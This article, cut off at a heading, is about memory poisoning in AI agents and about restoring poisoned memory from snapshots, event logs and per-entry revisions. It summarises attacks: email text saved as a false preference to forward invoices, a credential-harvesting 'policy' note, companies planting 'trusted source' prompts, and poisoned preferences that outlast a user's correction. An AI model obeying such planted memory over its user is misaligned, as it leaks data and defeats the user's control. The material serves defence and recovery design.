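# Restoring an AI agent's memory to a state from before it was infected

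## How an agent's memory is infected and what restoring it means

An AI agent is a program that uses a large language model to carry out tasks by calling tools, such as a mail client, a web browser or a payment service. The model works only from the text in its context window, which is lost when a session ends. Many agents therefore keep a memory, a separate store that they write to in one session and read in later ones. It can hold facts about the user, preferences, summaries of earlier conversations, standing instructions and notes on unfinished tasks.

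An agent fills its memory partly from outside material and acts on it later, so attackers can use the memory to plant instructions. If a malicious sentence from an email or web page ends up there, the agent may keep following it for weeks after the source is gone. Security researchers call this attack memory poisoning. An infection is malicious content that has entered the memory and can steer later sessions. One remedy is to restore the memory from a copy made before the infection, as an administrator restores a damaged database from a backup. The operator needs a usable copy and a way to tell whether it is clean, and must accept losing whatever the agent has legitimately learned since the copy was made.

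### What an agent stores

*From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (Dash, Ge and colleagues, 2026) divides lasting memory by what it contains. Factual memory holds statements about the user or the environment, such as a preference or a company policy. Experience memory records what the agent tried on past tasks and how it turned out. Procedural memory holds sequences of steps that the agent loads and follows when a matching task comes up. An infection in procedural memory can do more damage than one in the other two kinds because the steps directly govern what the agent does.

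Text enters the agent's memory store in four ways. A person or a document may explicitly tell the agent to remember something, and the agent saves it as given. The system prompt, which contains the developer's fixed instructions, may tell the model to save whatever seems relevant and let it decide what qualifies. Some agents also save completed tasks as reusable procedures. Finally, in a process called compaction, the model saves a summary of the conversation when it nears the limit of the context window or the session ends. Compaction prompts typically do not require the model to separate the user's words from web page text, so a malicious sentence can enter the summary alongside legitimate ones. Most systems also keep no reliable record of provenance, that is, which inputs each stored item came from.

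Agents differ in how they read their memory back. Hermes, an agent from Nous Research, copies its memory into the system prompt at the start of every session, so a bad note is present even when the task doesn't call for it. OpenClaw reads its memory only when it calls a search tool. On a benchmark of 3,240 test cases, Dash and colleagues got malicious instructions into Hermes's memory in 66.67% of attempts on average, and into OpenClaw's in 34.25%. Once there, the instructions changed the agent's behaviour in a follow-up session 64.70% of the time on Hermes and 17.40% on OpenClaw. Both agents ran on the same model, GPT-OSS-120B, which suggests that the gap comes from how they handle memory. The absolute rates might well differ with another model.

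Filters on incoming content catch only part of this. PromptArmor, the best balanced of the four detectors in the same study, flagged 84.44% of the payloads that contained recognisable commands and 42.50% of those that did not. One payload without such commands is a line in a network document stating that re-entering one's credentials at a certain address is standard procedure. A person checking an old copy of the memory for infection would also have trouble spotting this line, because it reads like company policy.

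### From a document to a harmful action

*MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that opens an email about invoices during an ordinary task. The email falsely claims that the user wants outgoing invoices forwarded to a certain address. When the session ends, the memory system processes the session's record and saves the claim as a user preference. Some sessions later, the user asks the agent to send an invoice. The system searches the memory for anything relevant to the request, finds the preference and adds it to the model's input along with the request. The agent sends the invoice and forwards a copy to the attacker. The saved preference can make the agent leak every later invoice, whereas without a memory it might have leaked only one.

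The sequence can be written as two operations that repeat. Let $M_t$ be the memory after session $t$, $x_t$ the user's request in that session, and $\tau_t$ the full record of the session, including whatever the tools returned. Then

$c_t = \rho(M_{t-1}, x_t)$ and $M_t = U(M_{t-1}, \tau_t)$.

The retrieval step $\rho$ selects the stored material $c_t$ to give the model, and the update step $U$ writes the new memory at the end of the session. Each memory state is built from the previous one, so malicious content that enters in session $t_0$ can be present in $M_{t_0}$ and every later state.

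To measure each stage, Yang and colleagues built 93 sequences of office, travel, banking and messaging tasks, each 3 to 35 sessions long. They appended one malicious text to a tool result in the first session, then let the agent, which ran on OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Luna, continue without further interference. They repeated this with five memory systems.

| Memory system | Runs in which the text entered memory | Later tasks in which it came back | Later tasks in which the agent carried out the attacker's aim | Runs with at least one such task |
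|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 98.9% | 89.8% | 21.0% | 45.7% |
| Graphiti | 98.4% | 33.4% | 7.8% | 24.7% |
| Letta | 98.9% | 64.9% | 15.3% | 16.7% |
| Mem0 | 60.8% | 56.7% | 7.9% | 14.5% |
| Memora | 97.9% | 86.2% | 20.4% | 38.7% |

Every system except Mem0 almost always stored the malicious text. Mem0 has a model extract facts from the session, which probably loses some of that text. The systems also differed in retrieval. In one Graphiti run that the researchers inspected, the store contained the malicious text word for word, but the search returned only facts about relations between entities, which didn't include it.

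The attacks in the table were unrefined. When a second model rewrote their text to suit each memory system, the share of runs with at least one harmful later task rose to between 30% and 71%. The share fell when the memory was already full of harmless material. After about fifty ordinary conversations, no run with Letta had a harmful later task, but 45% of runs with Memora still did.

The infection also spreads within the memory. When the agent retrieves the malicious note and acts on it, the record of that session is saved to memory, sometimes as a new entry containing the same instruction. Depending on the system, 18% to 40% of later tasks in which malicious content came back involved an entry that the agent had written or altered after the original infection. With the refined attacks, the range was 37% to 63%. Deleting the original note may therefore leave these later entries in place,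 which is a reason to restore the whole memory rather than remove single entries.

### Companies that plant recommendations

In February 2026, Microsoft (2026) documented attempts of this kind outside the laboratory. During a 60-day period, its security researchers reviewed links to AI assistants in email traffic and found 50 distinct prompts, from 31 companies in more than a dozen industries, that tried to plant a recommendation in the reader's assistant. The link was typically behind a "Summarize with AI" button. Clicking it opened the assistant with a prompt already filled in, which asked for a summary of the page and then told the assistant to remember the company as a trusted source, or as the place to go for some subject in future conversations. All the companies were real businesses, including a security vendor, and the code for the buttons came from freely available software.

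Microsoft illustrates the possible consequence with an imaginary finance chief who clicks such a button, forgets about it, and weeks later asks an assistant to compare cloud providers, then commits millions to the one it recommends. The 50 prompts are evidence only of attempts, because Microsoft doesn't say how many assistants stored the instruction. It notes that the effect varied by platform and over time, and it could no longer reproduce several behaviours that people had reported in its own Copilot. The purpose of the prompts was also advertising rather than theft.

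Microsoft advises users to review their saved memories, delete any they do not remember creating, and consider a reset after clicking a questionable link. Deletion works if the user recognises the entry as one they did not create. A reset erases the whole memory, including every legitimate preference.

In April 2026, Cisco published a demonstration that went further, using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. Claude Code kept notes in files whose first 200 lines were loaded into its system prompt, where the model treated them as rules from the user. Cisco's researchers inserted their own text into those files through a software package that the user had agreed to install. When asked where to keep a secret access key, the agent then recommended a source file and gave no security warning. Anthropic responded by removing user memories from the system prompt in version 2.1.50. In Help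 Net Security's *Agentic AI memory attacks spread across sessions and users* (2026), Idan Habler, one of the Cisco researchers, said a single poisoned item could spread to other sessions, other users and the helper agents that a main agent starts. The attack also changed settings outside the memory files, so restoring only those files would not have cleaned the machine.

### Why telling the agent to stop is not enough

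A user who notices odd behaviour may tell the agent to behave differently. Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested whether this works in *From Storage to Steering*. They gave each agent pairs of tools that did the same job, one labelled safe and the other risky, and told it to prefer the safe one by default. The agent then received a request to store a lasting preference for the risky tool. After the researchers restarted the agent to clear the conversation, it used the risky tool when asked to draft an email reply. The user then wrote that risky tools might be unsafe and that they wanted the safe ones, but the agent went back to the risky tool on the tasks that followed.

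It did so in 100% of trials with GPT-5 mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, each on two common agent frameworks, LangChain and LlamaIndex. Agents whose memory was empty or held a harmless preference never deviated. The researchers kept the conversation running after the correction, so a cleared context window cannot explain the relapse. The correction had not changed the stored note, so each new task triggered a retrieval that put the old preference back into the model's context.

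This result comes from a narrow test. The correction was a general remark, and nobody asked the agent to delete or overwrite the preference. An agent with a working deletion tool might do better if the user can tell it which note to delete. The system prompt also told the agent to follow stored preferences, and the models date from 2025. In a related test without any correction, Xu and colleagues removed the wording that let stored preferences take priority, and the agents still chose the risky tool in 94.4% to 100% of tasks.

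In a stricter arrangement, the researchers put the developer's rules in a separate store and stated in the system prompt that these rules outrank any preference. Claude's use of the risky tool fell to 2.8% on LangChain but only to 58.3% on LlamaIndex, where Gemini's stayed at 100%. The effect varies too much between models and frameworks for such an instruction to be a good remedy for infected memory. In its June 2026 guidance, Microsoft likewise says that prompting alone is not a reliable security boundary and that deterministic systems outside the model should control access to memory.

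### Choosing a restore point

Lasting recovery requires changing the stored memory itself, and for that the operator needs a record of its earlier states. A snapshot, also called a checkpoint, is a complete copy of the memory at one moment. An event log is an append-only record of every change to the memory, in order, which means that existing entries are never altered or removed. The restore point is the snapshot or log position to which the operator returns the memory.

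Rollback means returning the memory to the restore point and dropping what the agent wrote after it. In *ChronoMem* (2026), a version-control system for agent memory, every read after a rollback must behave as if only the restored state existed. The storage layer enforces this rule without relying on the model to comply. Replay means applying recorded events again after a restore to rebuild later state. An operator who can tell the good events from the bad could replay the good ones and recover part of what the agent had learned since the restore point. The retained benign state is the share of legitimate memory that is still present and usable at the end. None of these operations reverses a side effect, such as a payment or a message the agent has already sent.

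To choose a restore point with confidence, the operator must know the infection time, the moment when the first malicious content entered the memory. Usually the operator knows only when someone noticed the infection. The time between the two is the detection delay, and attackers can lengthen it. In the MemoryDojo runs with plain attacks, the agent carried out the attacker's aim in the session where it read the malicious text only 21% to 25% of the time, so in most runs an operator would have noticed nothing unusual that day. In Homeland Security Newswire's *AI Agents Can Now Remember and Hackers Can "Poison" Their Memories*, a researcher who studied 2,614 simulated attacks on agents with memory reports that attacks that drift slowly or wait for a trigger could pass step-by-step checks until their effects appeared in later interactions.

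Even the date of the malicious document may differ from the date the memory was infected. Microsoft's June guidance describes a hypothetical user who opens a shared file containing hidden instructions. Nothing happens until days later, when an unrelated conversation triggers the instructions and the assistant writes the attacker's content into its memory. Microsoft 365 Copilot records memory updates in an organisation's audit logs, which help an investigator date the change after recognising the malicious update among the ordinary ones.

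The operator has to choose how far back to restore. A recent restore point preserves most of the agent's legitimate work but may already contain the infection, in which case the rollback restores the malicious note while everyone believes the problem is solved. An older restore point is more likely to be clean but discards more of what the agent has learned.

Suppose a company has a purchasing assistant that reads suppliers' emails, compares quotations and prepares orders. Its memory holds agreed prices, delivery problems, approved suppliers and the habits of individual buyers. The system saves ten snapshots of this memory, one at the end of each day from day 0 to day 9. On day 10, an employee notices and reports that the assistant keeps steering orders towards a supplier nobody approved. By then the assistant has summarised and rewritten its notes several times, and nobody knows on which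 day the infection began.

Suppose the malicious note arrived during day 4. The snapshots of days 0 to 3 are then clean, and those of days 4 to 9 are infected. A rollback to day 9 would lose only what the assistant learned on day 10, but it would bring the note back. A rollback to day 3 would remove the note, along with six full days of new prices and buyers' corrections and the work of day 10. A rollback to day 0 would lose three more days of work for no gain. On day 10, however, the company does not know when the note arrived, so it has to weigh the chance that each snapshot is infected against the work that a rollback to it would destroy.

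## ChronoMem, which saves the whole memory at every write

The purchasing company takes snapshots daily, so if the malicious note arrived on the afternoon of day 4, rolling back to day 3 would also discard the prices from the morning of day 4. *ChronoMem*, built by researchers at Purdue and Rutgers universities, saves a complete copy of the memory after every write, so the company could return to the moment just before the note. It extends Google's Agent Development Kit, an open-source framework for building agents. The kit's own rewind function covers only a single session.

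### Saving and restoring a version

When the agent stores something, such as the news that a user has moved to New York, ChronoMem takes the following steps in one database transaction, so either all of them take effect or none does:

1. It gives the event a sequence number and a timestamp and appends it to the event log.
2. It builds a snapshot of the whole memory as it stands after the event.
3. It stores the snapshot under a new version number, together with a short description of the change.
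4. It moves a pointer called HEAD to the new version.

HEAD marks the version that the agent currently reads. The name comes from Git, the program that most software developers use to track versions of their code. If the log contains the events $e_1, e_2, \dots$, the snapshot of version $v_j$ is

$S(v_j) = \mathrm{snap}(\langle e_1, \dots, e_{t_j} \rangle)$,

where $t_j$ is the number of the last event that the version covers. The log alone would be enough to rebuild any version by replay, but ChronoMem stores the finished result so that a rollback only has to load it.

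A rollback loads the snapshot of the chosen version, replaces the current memory with it, points HEAD at that version and deletes all later versions. These steps also form one transaction. If the agent keeps a separate search index, which finds entries by their words or meaning, ChronoMem tries to update it only after the transaction has finished. The rollback stands even if this update fails, and an operator can safely repeat the update.

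Each rollback covers the memory of one user in one application. If a poisoned entry has spread to other users, the operator has to roll back each user's memory separately, possibly to a different version each time.

### Matching a request to a version

Users don't know version numbers, so ChronoMem also lets them ask in plain language, for example to go back to before the conversation about a trip to Paris. It compares the request with the stored description of each version. Each description contains the facts that the write added, changed or removed, a short summary, the type of update, and labels such as the session number and time. Because the search reads only these descriptions, the amount of computation depends on the number of versions, not the size of the memory.

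Two searches run in parallel. The lexical search ranks the descriptions by the words they share with the request, using a standard formula called BM25. The semantic search converts each text into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and ranks the descriptions by how close their embeddings are to that of the request. ChronoMem then merges the two rankings by reciprocal rank fusion:

$$\mathrm{RRF}(v_j \mid q) = \sum_{m \in \{\text{lex},\,\text{sem}\}} \frac{1}{k_0 + \mathrm{rank}_m(v_j)}$$

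Here $q$ is the request, $\mathrm{rank}_m(v_j)$ is the position of version $v_j$ in ranking $m$, counted from 1, and $k_0$ is a constant, commonly 60. A version that comes first in the lexical search and eighth in the semantic search scores $1/61 + 1/68 \approx 0.0311$. A version that comes third in both searches scores higher, at $2/63 \approx 0.0317$. With a constant as large as 60, first place in one search adds only slightly more to the score than a somewhat lower place, so versions that rank fairly well in both searches come out ahead.

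A second model, called a reranker, can then read the request together with each of the top descriptions and reorder them. ChronoMem restores the version ranked first. An operator who already knows the version number can restore that version without searching.

### Testing an agent that has already seen too much

The researchers adapted LoCoMo and MemoryAgentBench, two benchmarks of long conversations that other groups had built to test whether agents remember what they read. The agent first reads the complete history, then receives a plain-language request to return to an earlier point. After the rollback, it must answer questions or summarise events as if nothing later had happened.

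The researchers generated the requests from templates, such as "undo the update about" a particular fact, and had a language model paraphrase them. No request contained a version number, a date or a session number. They also discarded any request that did not point to a single place in the history, which makes the test easier than real use.

They first measured how often the search found the right version:

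| Method | LoCoMo: exact match | LoCoMo: right version in top five | MemoryAgentBench: exact match | MemoryAgentBench: right version in top five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical search only | 9.3% | 22.3% | 14.1% | 44.6% |
| Semantic search only | 8.7% | 23.6% | 12.7% | 46.4% |
| Both, merged by rank fusion | 12.0% | 28.1% | 24.3% | 53.8% |
| ChronoMem, with reranker | 20.5% | 38.9% | 33.4% | 60.2% |

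The paper's text and table report different results for ChronoMem on MemoryAgentBench. The text gives 39.4% for exact matches and 65.2% for the top five, while the table gives 33.4% and 60.2%. By either set of figures, ChronoMem picked the wrong version more often than the right one. Some of the misses were close, and the chosen version was either the right one or near it in 31.2% of cases on LoCoMo and 58.0% on MemoryAgentBench. The paper defines "near" in two ways, one twice as wide as the other.

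The researchers then compared ChronoMem with three ways of imitating a rollback without restoring anything. The prompt-only agent kept its current memory and received the undo request along with the question. The full-history agent received the whole conversation and an instruction to answer as if the rollback had happened. The retrieval-only agent answered from the stored passages that most resembled the question. The LoCoMo scores are F1, which measures how closely the words of an answer match those of the reference answer, and the MemoryAgentBench scores are the share of correct answers.

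| Method | LoCoMo: Llama-3.1-8B | LoCoMo: Qwen2.5-7B | LoCoMo: Mistral-7B | MemoryAgentBench: Llama-3.1-8B | MemoryAgentBench: Qwen2.5-7B | MemoryAgentBench: Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt-only | 2.3% | 2.8% | 0.9% | 0.8% | 1.2% | 0.0% |
| Full-history | 19.3% | 20.6% | 13.5% | 21.3% | 24.7% | 14.9% |
| Retrieval-only | 28.9% | 27.1% | 19.4% | 35.5% | 34.2% | 31.0% |
| ChronoMem | 36.1% | 38.5% | 31.3% | 53.8% | 55.1% | 44.6% |

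ChronoMem beat retrieval, the strongest alternative, by 7 to 12 percentage points on LoCoMo and by 14 to 21 on MemoryAgentBench. It also led on summaries, but by smaller margins. On MemoryAgentBench its summaries scored between 7% and 14%, compared with 1% to 8% for the best alternative, so even the restored agent summarised poorly.

The prompt-only agent's near-zero results probably make instructions look less effective than they are. The full-history agent received a similar instruction and also saw all the later events, yet scored far higher. The prompt-only agent may have been given too little of the conversation. All three models are also small and date from 2023 and 2024, and a current frontier model might be much better at ignoring later events when told to.

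The question-answering scores have a more serious limitation when a memory is infected, because a correct answer doesn't show that the restored version is clean. On LoCoMo, ChronoMem restored the wrong version about four times out of five but still answered a fair share of the questions. Neighbouring versions often contain the same facts, so ChronoMem can answer correctly from the wrong one. The purchasing assistant could likewise answer every question about prices correctly from a version that already contains the malicious note. The researchers planned to record whether answers contained facts from after the rollback point, which would have come closer to measuring whether the restored version was clean, but their result tables don't include these figures.

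### Undoing an infection with ChronoMem

The researchers give memory poisoning as one reason for building ChronoMem, but they did not test it against any attack. In their requests, the user also already knows what to undo. The employee who reports the purchasing assistant on day 10 knows only that orders keep going to an unapproved supplier. The company needs to find the earliest infected version, but the search ranks versions by how closely they resemble the request. A search for the supplier's name might therefore return a later write in which the assistant summarised its own notes, instead of the write that introduced the name.

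An attacker can make the search harder. The note about re-entering credentials that Dash and colleagues used would probably produce a description that looks like an ordinary policy update. The attacker also supplies part of the text that the search ranks, because the description records what a write added, and could try to fill a note with words that keep it out of the results or lead the search to another version.

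Choosing the wrong version is difficult to correct because the rollback deletes every later version. If the chosen version is too old, the company loses good versions it could have restored instead. The researchers compare the rollback to Git's "reset" command. They leave support for branches, which would preserve the later versions, to future work.

The deletion also destroys evidence, because an investigator could have compared successive snapshots to find out when the note arrived and which other entries changed with it. The raw events may survive, since the published restore procedure does not mention the event log. If they do, the software has to build its next snapshot from the restored memory, because replaying the whole log would bring the malicious event back. An operator can avoid most of these losses by copying the database before the rollback and inspecting several versions before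 choosing one by number.

The search index needs a separate check. If its update fails after the rollback, the main store is clean but the index may still contain the malicious note, and an agent that searches the index could retrieve it. The operator should keep the agent stopped until the index matches the restored version, or rebuild the index from scratch. The paper does not measure how often the update fails.

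### The storage cost of full copies

Suppose that every write adds 1 KB to the memory and that the agent deletes nothing. The first snapshot takes 1 KB, the second 2 KB, and so on. After $n$ writes, the snapshots together take

$1 + 2 + \dots + n = \dfrac{n(n+1)}{2}$ KB.

For 1,000 writes, the snapshots take about 500 MB, while the event log takes 1 MB. For 10,000 writes, the snapshots take about 50 GB and the log takes 10 MB. An agent that mostly replaces old entries needs less storage. If its memory stays at 100 KB, 1,000 snapshots take 100 MB. The paper announces an analysis of ChronoMem's overhead but reports no measurements of storage or speed.

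Text takes up little space, and many companies could afford to store 500 MB per user. The space matters for recovery mainly because an operator who runs short of it will delete the oldest snapshots first, and those may be the only clean ones if the infection went undetected for a long time.

Copy-on-write avoids most of the duplication. The storage system divides the data into blocks, and each version is a list of references to blocks. When the agent changes an entry, the system leaves the old block in place, writes the new content to a new block and creates a new list that points to it. Versions share any unchanged blocks. To roll back, the system returns to an older list.

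If each 1 KB entry in the example occupies one block and each reference takes 8 bytes, the blocks take 1 MB and the lists of all 1,000 versions take about 4 MB, for a total of about 5 MB instead of 500 MB. Databases can reduce the total further by arranging the references in a tree, so that each write replaces only the few parts that lead to the changed block. But a damaged block damages every version that refers to it, so a company still needs a separate backup on another machine.

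MatrixOrigin's *Memoria*, a memory service for programming agents such as Claude Code and Codex, uses a database with copy-on-write storage. It offers snapshots, rollback, and branches (separate lines of versions that a user can compare and merge). The purchasing company could preserve the infected memory in a branch before rolling back the main line, which would keep the evidence that ChronoMem deletes. MatrixOrigin presents branches as a way to try out risky ideas, and its examples do not include recovery from an attack.

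Memoria also gives the agent tools to roll back its memory and to delete snapshots by name, prefix or age. An agent that obeys a planted instruction could delete the clean snapshots. A company that relies on snapshots for recovery should block the agent's access to these tools.

### Restoring one entry at a time

Google's Memory Bank, a managed memory service for agents, keeps a separate history for each entry. According to Google Cloud's *Memory revisions*, every change to an entry creates a new revision that nobody can alter. A rollback takes the name of one entry and the identifier of one of its revisions, and leaves the rest of the memory unchanged. The purchasing company could therefore restore a single corrupted entry and keep everything else the assistant has learned since day 4.

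This works badly when entries depend on each other. Suppose the assistant keeps one entry with the toner supplier's name and another with the account to pay for toner. On day 4, a fraudulent email leads it to change both. On day 10, the employee notices the wrong supplier and restores that entry alone.

| State of the memory | Toner supplier | Account for toner payments |
|---|---|---|
| Day 3 | Halden | ends in 20 |
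| Day 4, after the email | Brightline | ends in 77 |
| Day 10, after restoring the supplier entry | Halden | ends in 77 |

The assistant now orders from Halden but pays Brightline's account, a combination that did not exist before or during the attack. The partial repair also removed the visible symptom, so the employee has less reason to keep looking. Rolling the whole memory back to day 3 would restore both entries but lose the prices and corrections added since.

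Whole-memory versions can be inconsistent too. ChronoMem creates a version at every write, so if the assistant updates the supplier and the account in two writes, the version saved after the first write contains only one of the updates. An operator who restores to the end of a session is less likely to get such a version.

Memory Bank provides some ways to find related changes. A single request can extract facts from a conversation and create, update or delete several entries. The response lists the previous revision of every entry updated or deleted, so a company that saved the response can undo those changes one by one. A developer can also label each revision with its source and later filter an entry's history by that label. The company must set this up before the attack, and the investigator must look through the entries one at a time.

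To return the whole Memory Bank to day 3, an operator could restore each entry to its last revision from day 3 or earlier, delete the entries created since and recover the ones deleted since. A deleted entry can be recovered only within 48 hours, because its history is not available after that. Memory Bank can delete an entry on its own when new information appears to invalidate it, so an email claiming that Halden has gone out of business might cause the service to delete the entry on Halden. If that happened on day 4, the company could no longer recover the entry on day 10.

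Revisions also expire, after 365 days by default. According to Google Cloud, each revision has its own expiry date, so the correct revision of a rarely changed entry can apparently expire before an attack. If the assistant recorded the payment account 400 days ago and an attacker changes it today, the only revision with the correct account has already expired. With a 30-day limit, which the documentation uses as an example, the same would be true of every entry that had not changed for a month. A developer can also switch revisions off for the whole store or for a single request, and changes made while they are off leave no revision.

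Google's rollback appears to preserve the record of the infection. *Vertex AI Agent Engine introduced Memory Revisions!*, a post on Google's developer forum, compares the rollback to Git's "revert" command, which undoes a change by adding a new one that reverses it and leaves the old versions in place.

Restoring single entries suits cases where the operator knows every entry the attack touched and wants to keep the rest. Such cases may be uncommon, because the agents in MemoryDojo copied malicious content into other entries.

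### What other vendors provide

Anthropic hosts agents whose memory consists of text documents in a shared store. Anthropic's *Using agent memory* warns that untrusted input could poison the store. Each change to a document creates a new version that later edits do not overwrite. The service has no restore command, so an operator retrieves the old version of a document and writes its text back, or creates the document again if the agent has deleted it.

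Anthropic keeps versions for 30 days, including those of deleted documents, and keeps the most recent versions regardless of age. On day 10, the purchasing company could therefore still recover a document that the agent had deleted on day 4. But 30 days is short for an infection that goes unnoticed for weeks, and Anthropic advises customers who need a longer history to export it.

The service can list the versions of all documents in a store together, so a program could work out what the store contained at a chosen moment. A store can hold 2,000 documents, and writing them back one by one while sessions are running could mix old and new content. It would be safer to write the recovered documents into a new store and archive the infected one. Archiving makes a store read-only and prevents new sessions from using it, but keeps the infected documents available for the investigation. After the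 investigation, the operator can erase the malicious text from old versions and keep the record of who made each change and when.

ChatGPT has two memory systems. In the older one, users could return saved memories to previous versions, according to TechRadar's *ChatGPT is smarter now that it's learned to forget* (October 2025). OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* still mentions a version history for saved memories, available on some plans and platforms. The newer system continually rewrites a summary of information about the user. OpenAI describes correction and deletion for this summary, but no version history.

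Microsoft's *Create and use memory in Foundry Agent Service (preview)* lists operations to create, read, update, list and delete single entries, and a related command that deletes everything stored for one user. A developer can also make entries expire after a set period. Expiry would eventually remove a malicious entry that is never updated, but the service resets an entry's last-updated time whenever it merges new information into it, so a malicious entry that the agent keeps updating could outlast the limit. AWS's *DeleteMemoryRecord* states that deleting a record from the AgentCore Memory service removes it permanently.

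Microsoft does not list a rollback among the operations for single entries. A company using the service can still read all the entries at regular intervals and store copies elsewhere, which gives it restore points that do not depend on the vendor.

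## Event-sourced agents, which rebuild memory from a log

ChronoMem and the vendors' services store the memory itself and keep earlier copies of it. In event sourcing, an established design in data systems, the program instead stores every change in an event log and computes the current memory by applying those changes, in order, to a starting state. The log is the authoritative record, and the program can discard the memory and recompute it at any time.

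Let $S_0$ be the starting state, usually an empty memory, and let $\mathrm{evolve}$ be the function that applies one event. The memory after $n$ events is

$S_n = \mathrm{evolve}(S_{n-1}, e_n)$,

and for a whole log $L = \langle e_1, \dots, e_n \rangle$ this becomes

$\mathrm{project}(L) = \mathrm{fold}(\mathrm{evolve}, S_0, L)$.

Here "fold" means applying a function to each item of a list in turn and carrying the result forward. If one event sets the price of toner to €42 and a later one sets it to €40, the memory contains €40 and the log contains both prices. The same log always produces the same memory if $\mathrm{evolve}$ depends only on the state and the event.

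Rebuilding from the beginning takes longer as the log grows. A program can therefore save a snapshot $S_k$ from time to time and apply only the events that came after it:

$S_n = \mathrm{fold}(\mathrm{evolve}, S_k, \langle e_{k+1}, \dots, e_n \rangle)$.

If the program takes a snapshot after every thousandth event, it can rebuild memory as it was at any point in a million-event log by applying at most 999 events. *ChronoMem* takes a snapshot at every write, so it doesn't have to apply any.

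If no clean snapshot survives, an operator can still rebuild the clean state from the log, and the only drawback is that it takes longer. But a company that deletes old log entries to save space loses this option.

### ActiveGraph, an agent built on its log

*The Log is the Agent* (Nakajima, 2026) describes ActiveGraph, an open-source program for running agents. Its log records the user's goal, the model's replies, the tool calls and their results, and any changes to the agent's rules. ActiveGraph uses the log to compute a graph of objects, such as companies, documents and claims, with labelled links between them. Routines called behaviours react to changes in the graph. A behaviour may call a model or a tool, and it adds its results to the log as new events, which can set off other behaviours.

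Each object in the graph carries a record of the behaviour and event that created it, provenance that most memory systems lack. An investigator who finds an unapproved supplier in a claim can trace the claim to a model call and then to a document. But if the prompt contained twenty notes, the record cannot show which of them the model relied on.

Language models can answer the same prompt differently, so running an agent twice may give different results. ActiveGraph makes a past run repeatable by recording every response from a model or tool. It stores each model response under a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if any part of the request changes, including the messages, model name, tool definitions or required output format. For a tool call, the hash covers the tool's name and arguments. When a behaviour makes the same request during a replay, ActiveGraph returns the recorded response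 instead of making a new call.

The behaviours must be repeatable too, so Nakajima sets rules for the people who write them:

- A behaviour may not read the clock or generate its own random numbers or identifiers. It takes the time from the recorded event and new identifiers from ActiveGraph.
- It may reach files and networks only through the model and tool functions that ActiveGraph provides.
- It may not depend on shared variables that change between runs.

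Nothing checks these rules in advance. A behaviour that reads the clock works normally the first time. The fault shows up only in a strict replay, in which ActiveGraph runs every behaviour again, compares each new event with the recorded one, and stops at the first difference. The default mode instead loads the recorded events and makes a fresh call wherever a request no longer matches, for example because a developer has edited a prompt. A strict replay without differences proves that the run is repeatable, but an infected run can pass as easily as a clean one.

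To fork a run, ActiveGraph copies its events up to a chosen point and rebuilds the graph from them using the recorded responses. The agent then continues with its own log. A fork at step 150 of a 200-step run therefore makes no new model calls before that step. The original log stays unchanged, which preserves the evidence of an infection. ActiveGraph can also list the objects and links that differ between the two runs.

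Nakajima demonstrates the design with an agent that researches three companies for an investor. The run produced 671 events, with 103 model calls and 48 tool calls, and repeating it gave the same counts. All responses came from prepared files, so the demonstration shows that the bookkeeping works but provides little evidence about live use. Nakajima did not measure how well the agent performs its tasks or test it against an attack. ActiveGraph has no snapshots yet, so it replays even a million-event log in full.

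### Three ways to replay a poisoned log

Suppose the purchasing assistant's log contains the eight events below. By day 10, an investigator has traced the orders to the unapproved supplier, Brightline, back to event 4. The model wrote events 6 and 8, and the program recorded the others directly from buyers and documents.

| Event | What happened | What it wrote to memory |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A buyer names the approved toner supplier | Toner supplier: Halden |
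| 2 | The assistant reads Halden's price list | Toner: €40 a cartridge |
| 3 | A buyer gives a delivery instruction | Deliver to the rear entrance |
| 4 | The assistant reads a fraudulent document | Toner supplier: Brightline |
| 5 | The assistant reads a paper merchant's price list | Paper: €4 a ream |
| 6 | The model summarises the notes, and the summary replaces them | Buy toner from Brightline at €40. Paper costs €4. Deliver to the rear entrance. |
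| 7 | A buyer sets a spending limit | Limit: €500 per order |
| 8 | The model orders toner | Ordered 10 cartridges from Brightline |

The summary in event 6 mixes the fraudulent supplier with good facts. It even attaches Halden's price to Brightline.

If the company replays all eight events with the recorded responses, the memory comes back exactly as it was. The program inserts the saved summary without calling the model, and the assistant keeps buying from Brightline. This is useful after a power failure, or when an investigator wants to reconstruct the input the model used to write the summary. But this kind of replay cannot remove the infection, because the fraudulent document is one of the events.

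A rollback replays only a prefix of the log, the events from the start up to a chosen point. After events 1 to 3, the memory contains Halden, the toner price and the delivery instruction. The log fully determines this result, and the program needs no model call to produce it. The rollback discards the paper price and the spending limit, although neither is related to the fraud. It also discards the assistant's only note of the Brightline order, which is still on its way.

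The company could instead remove only event 4, but if the program then reuses the saved text of event 6, the memory still names Brightline. *Revoked but Still Authoritative* (2026), a study of what happens when an operator withdraws a stored fact, describes the same problem. An agent's recorded decisions can preserve the fact even if a filter blocks the original.

The model therefore has to write the summary again. ActiveGraph's cache would force this, because without Brightline the prompt for event 6 would have a different hash, which would match no recorded response. The new summary would probably name Halden and keep the other facts, in which case all five legitimate facts would survive, compared with three after the rollback. But the old log doesn't contain the new summary, so it no longer determines the outcome. The model might leave out the paper price on one attempt and include it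 on the next, so someone has to read the result before the assistant uses it. Once ActiveGraph records the new response, later replays will reproduce it.

Running event 8 again is riskier because the model would probably now order toner from Halden. No recorded response would match this order, so the tool might actually place it, and the company would then have bought toner twice. An operator should disconnect any tool that can spend money or send messages before rerunning model calls. A framework's "replay" feature may make such calls again. In LangGraph, a widely used framework for building agents, replaying from a checkpoint skips the steps before it and reruns the later ones, including calls to models and outside services.

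Nakajima describes no command for removing an event from the middle of a log. An operator could fork the run after event 3 and give the new run the paper price and the spending limit as fresh inputs. *From Faulty Memories to Corrected Actions* (2026) describes a more systematic method, selective replay, and its experiments include poisoned memories. The program keeps the steps that the fault did not affect and withholds the outputs of the affected steps. It then reruns those steps in their original order, allowing them to read only from the repaired memory. In the purchasing example, the assistant could not consult the old summary while preparing the new order.

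The company can also leave out events 4, 6 and 8 and apply the other five. This recovers all five legitimate facts without a model call, and the chosen events again fully determine the result. It works here because every fact arrived as a separate event before the model summarised it. If an agent's memory consisted mainly of its own conclusions, this method could remove most of what it had learned.

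### Which points in a log are safe to resume from

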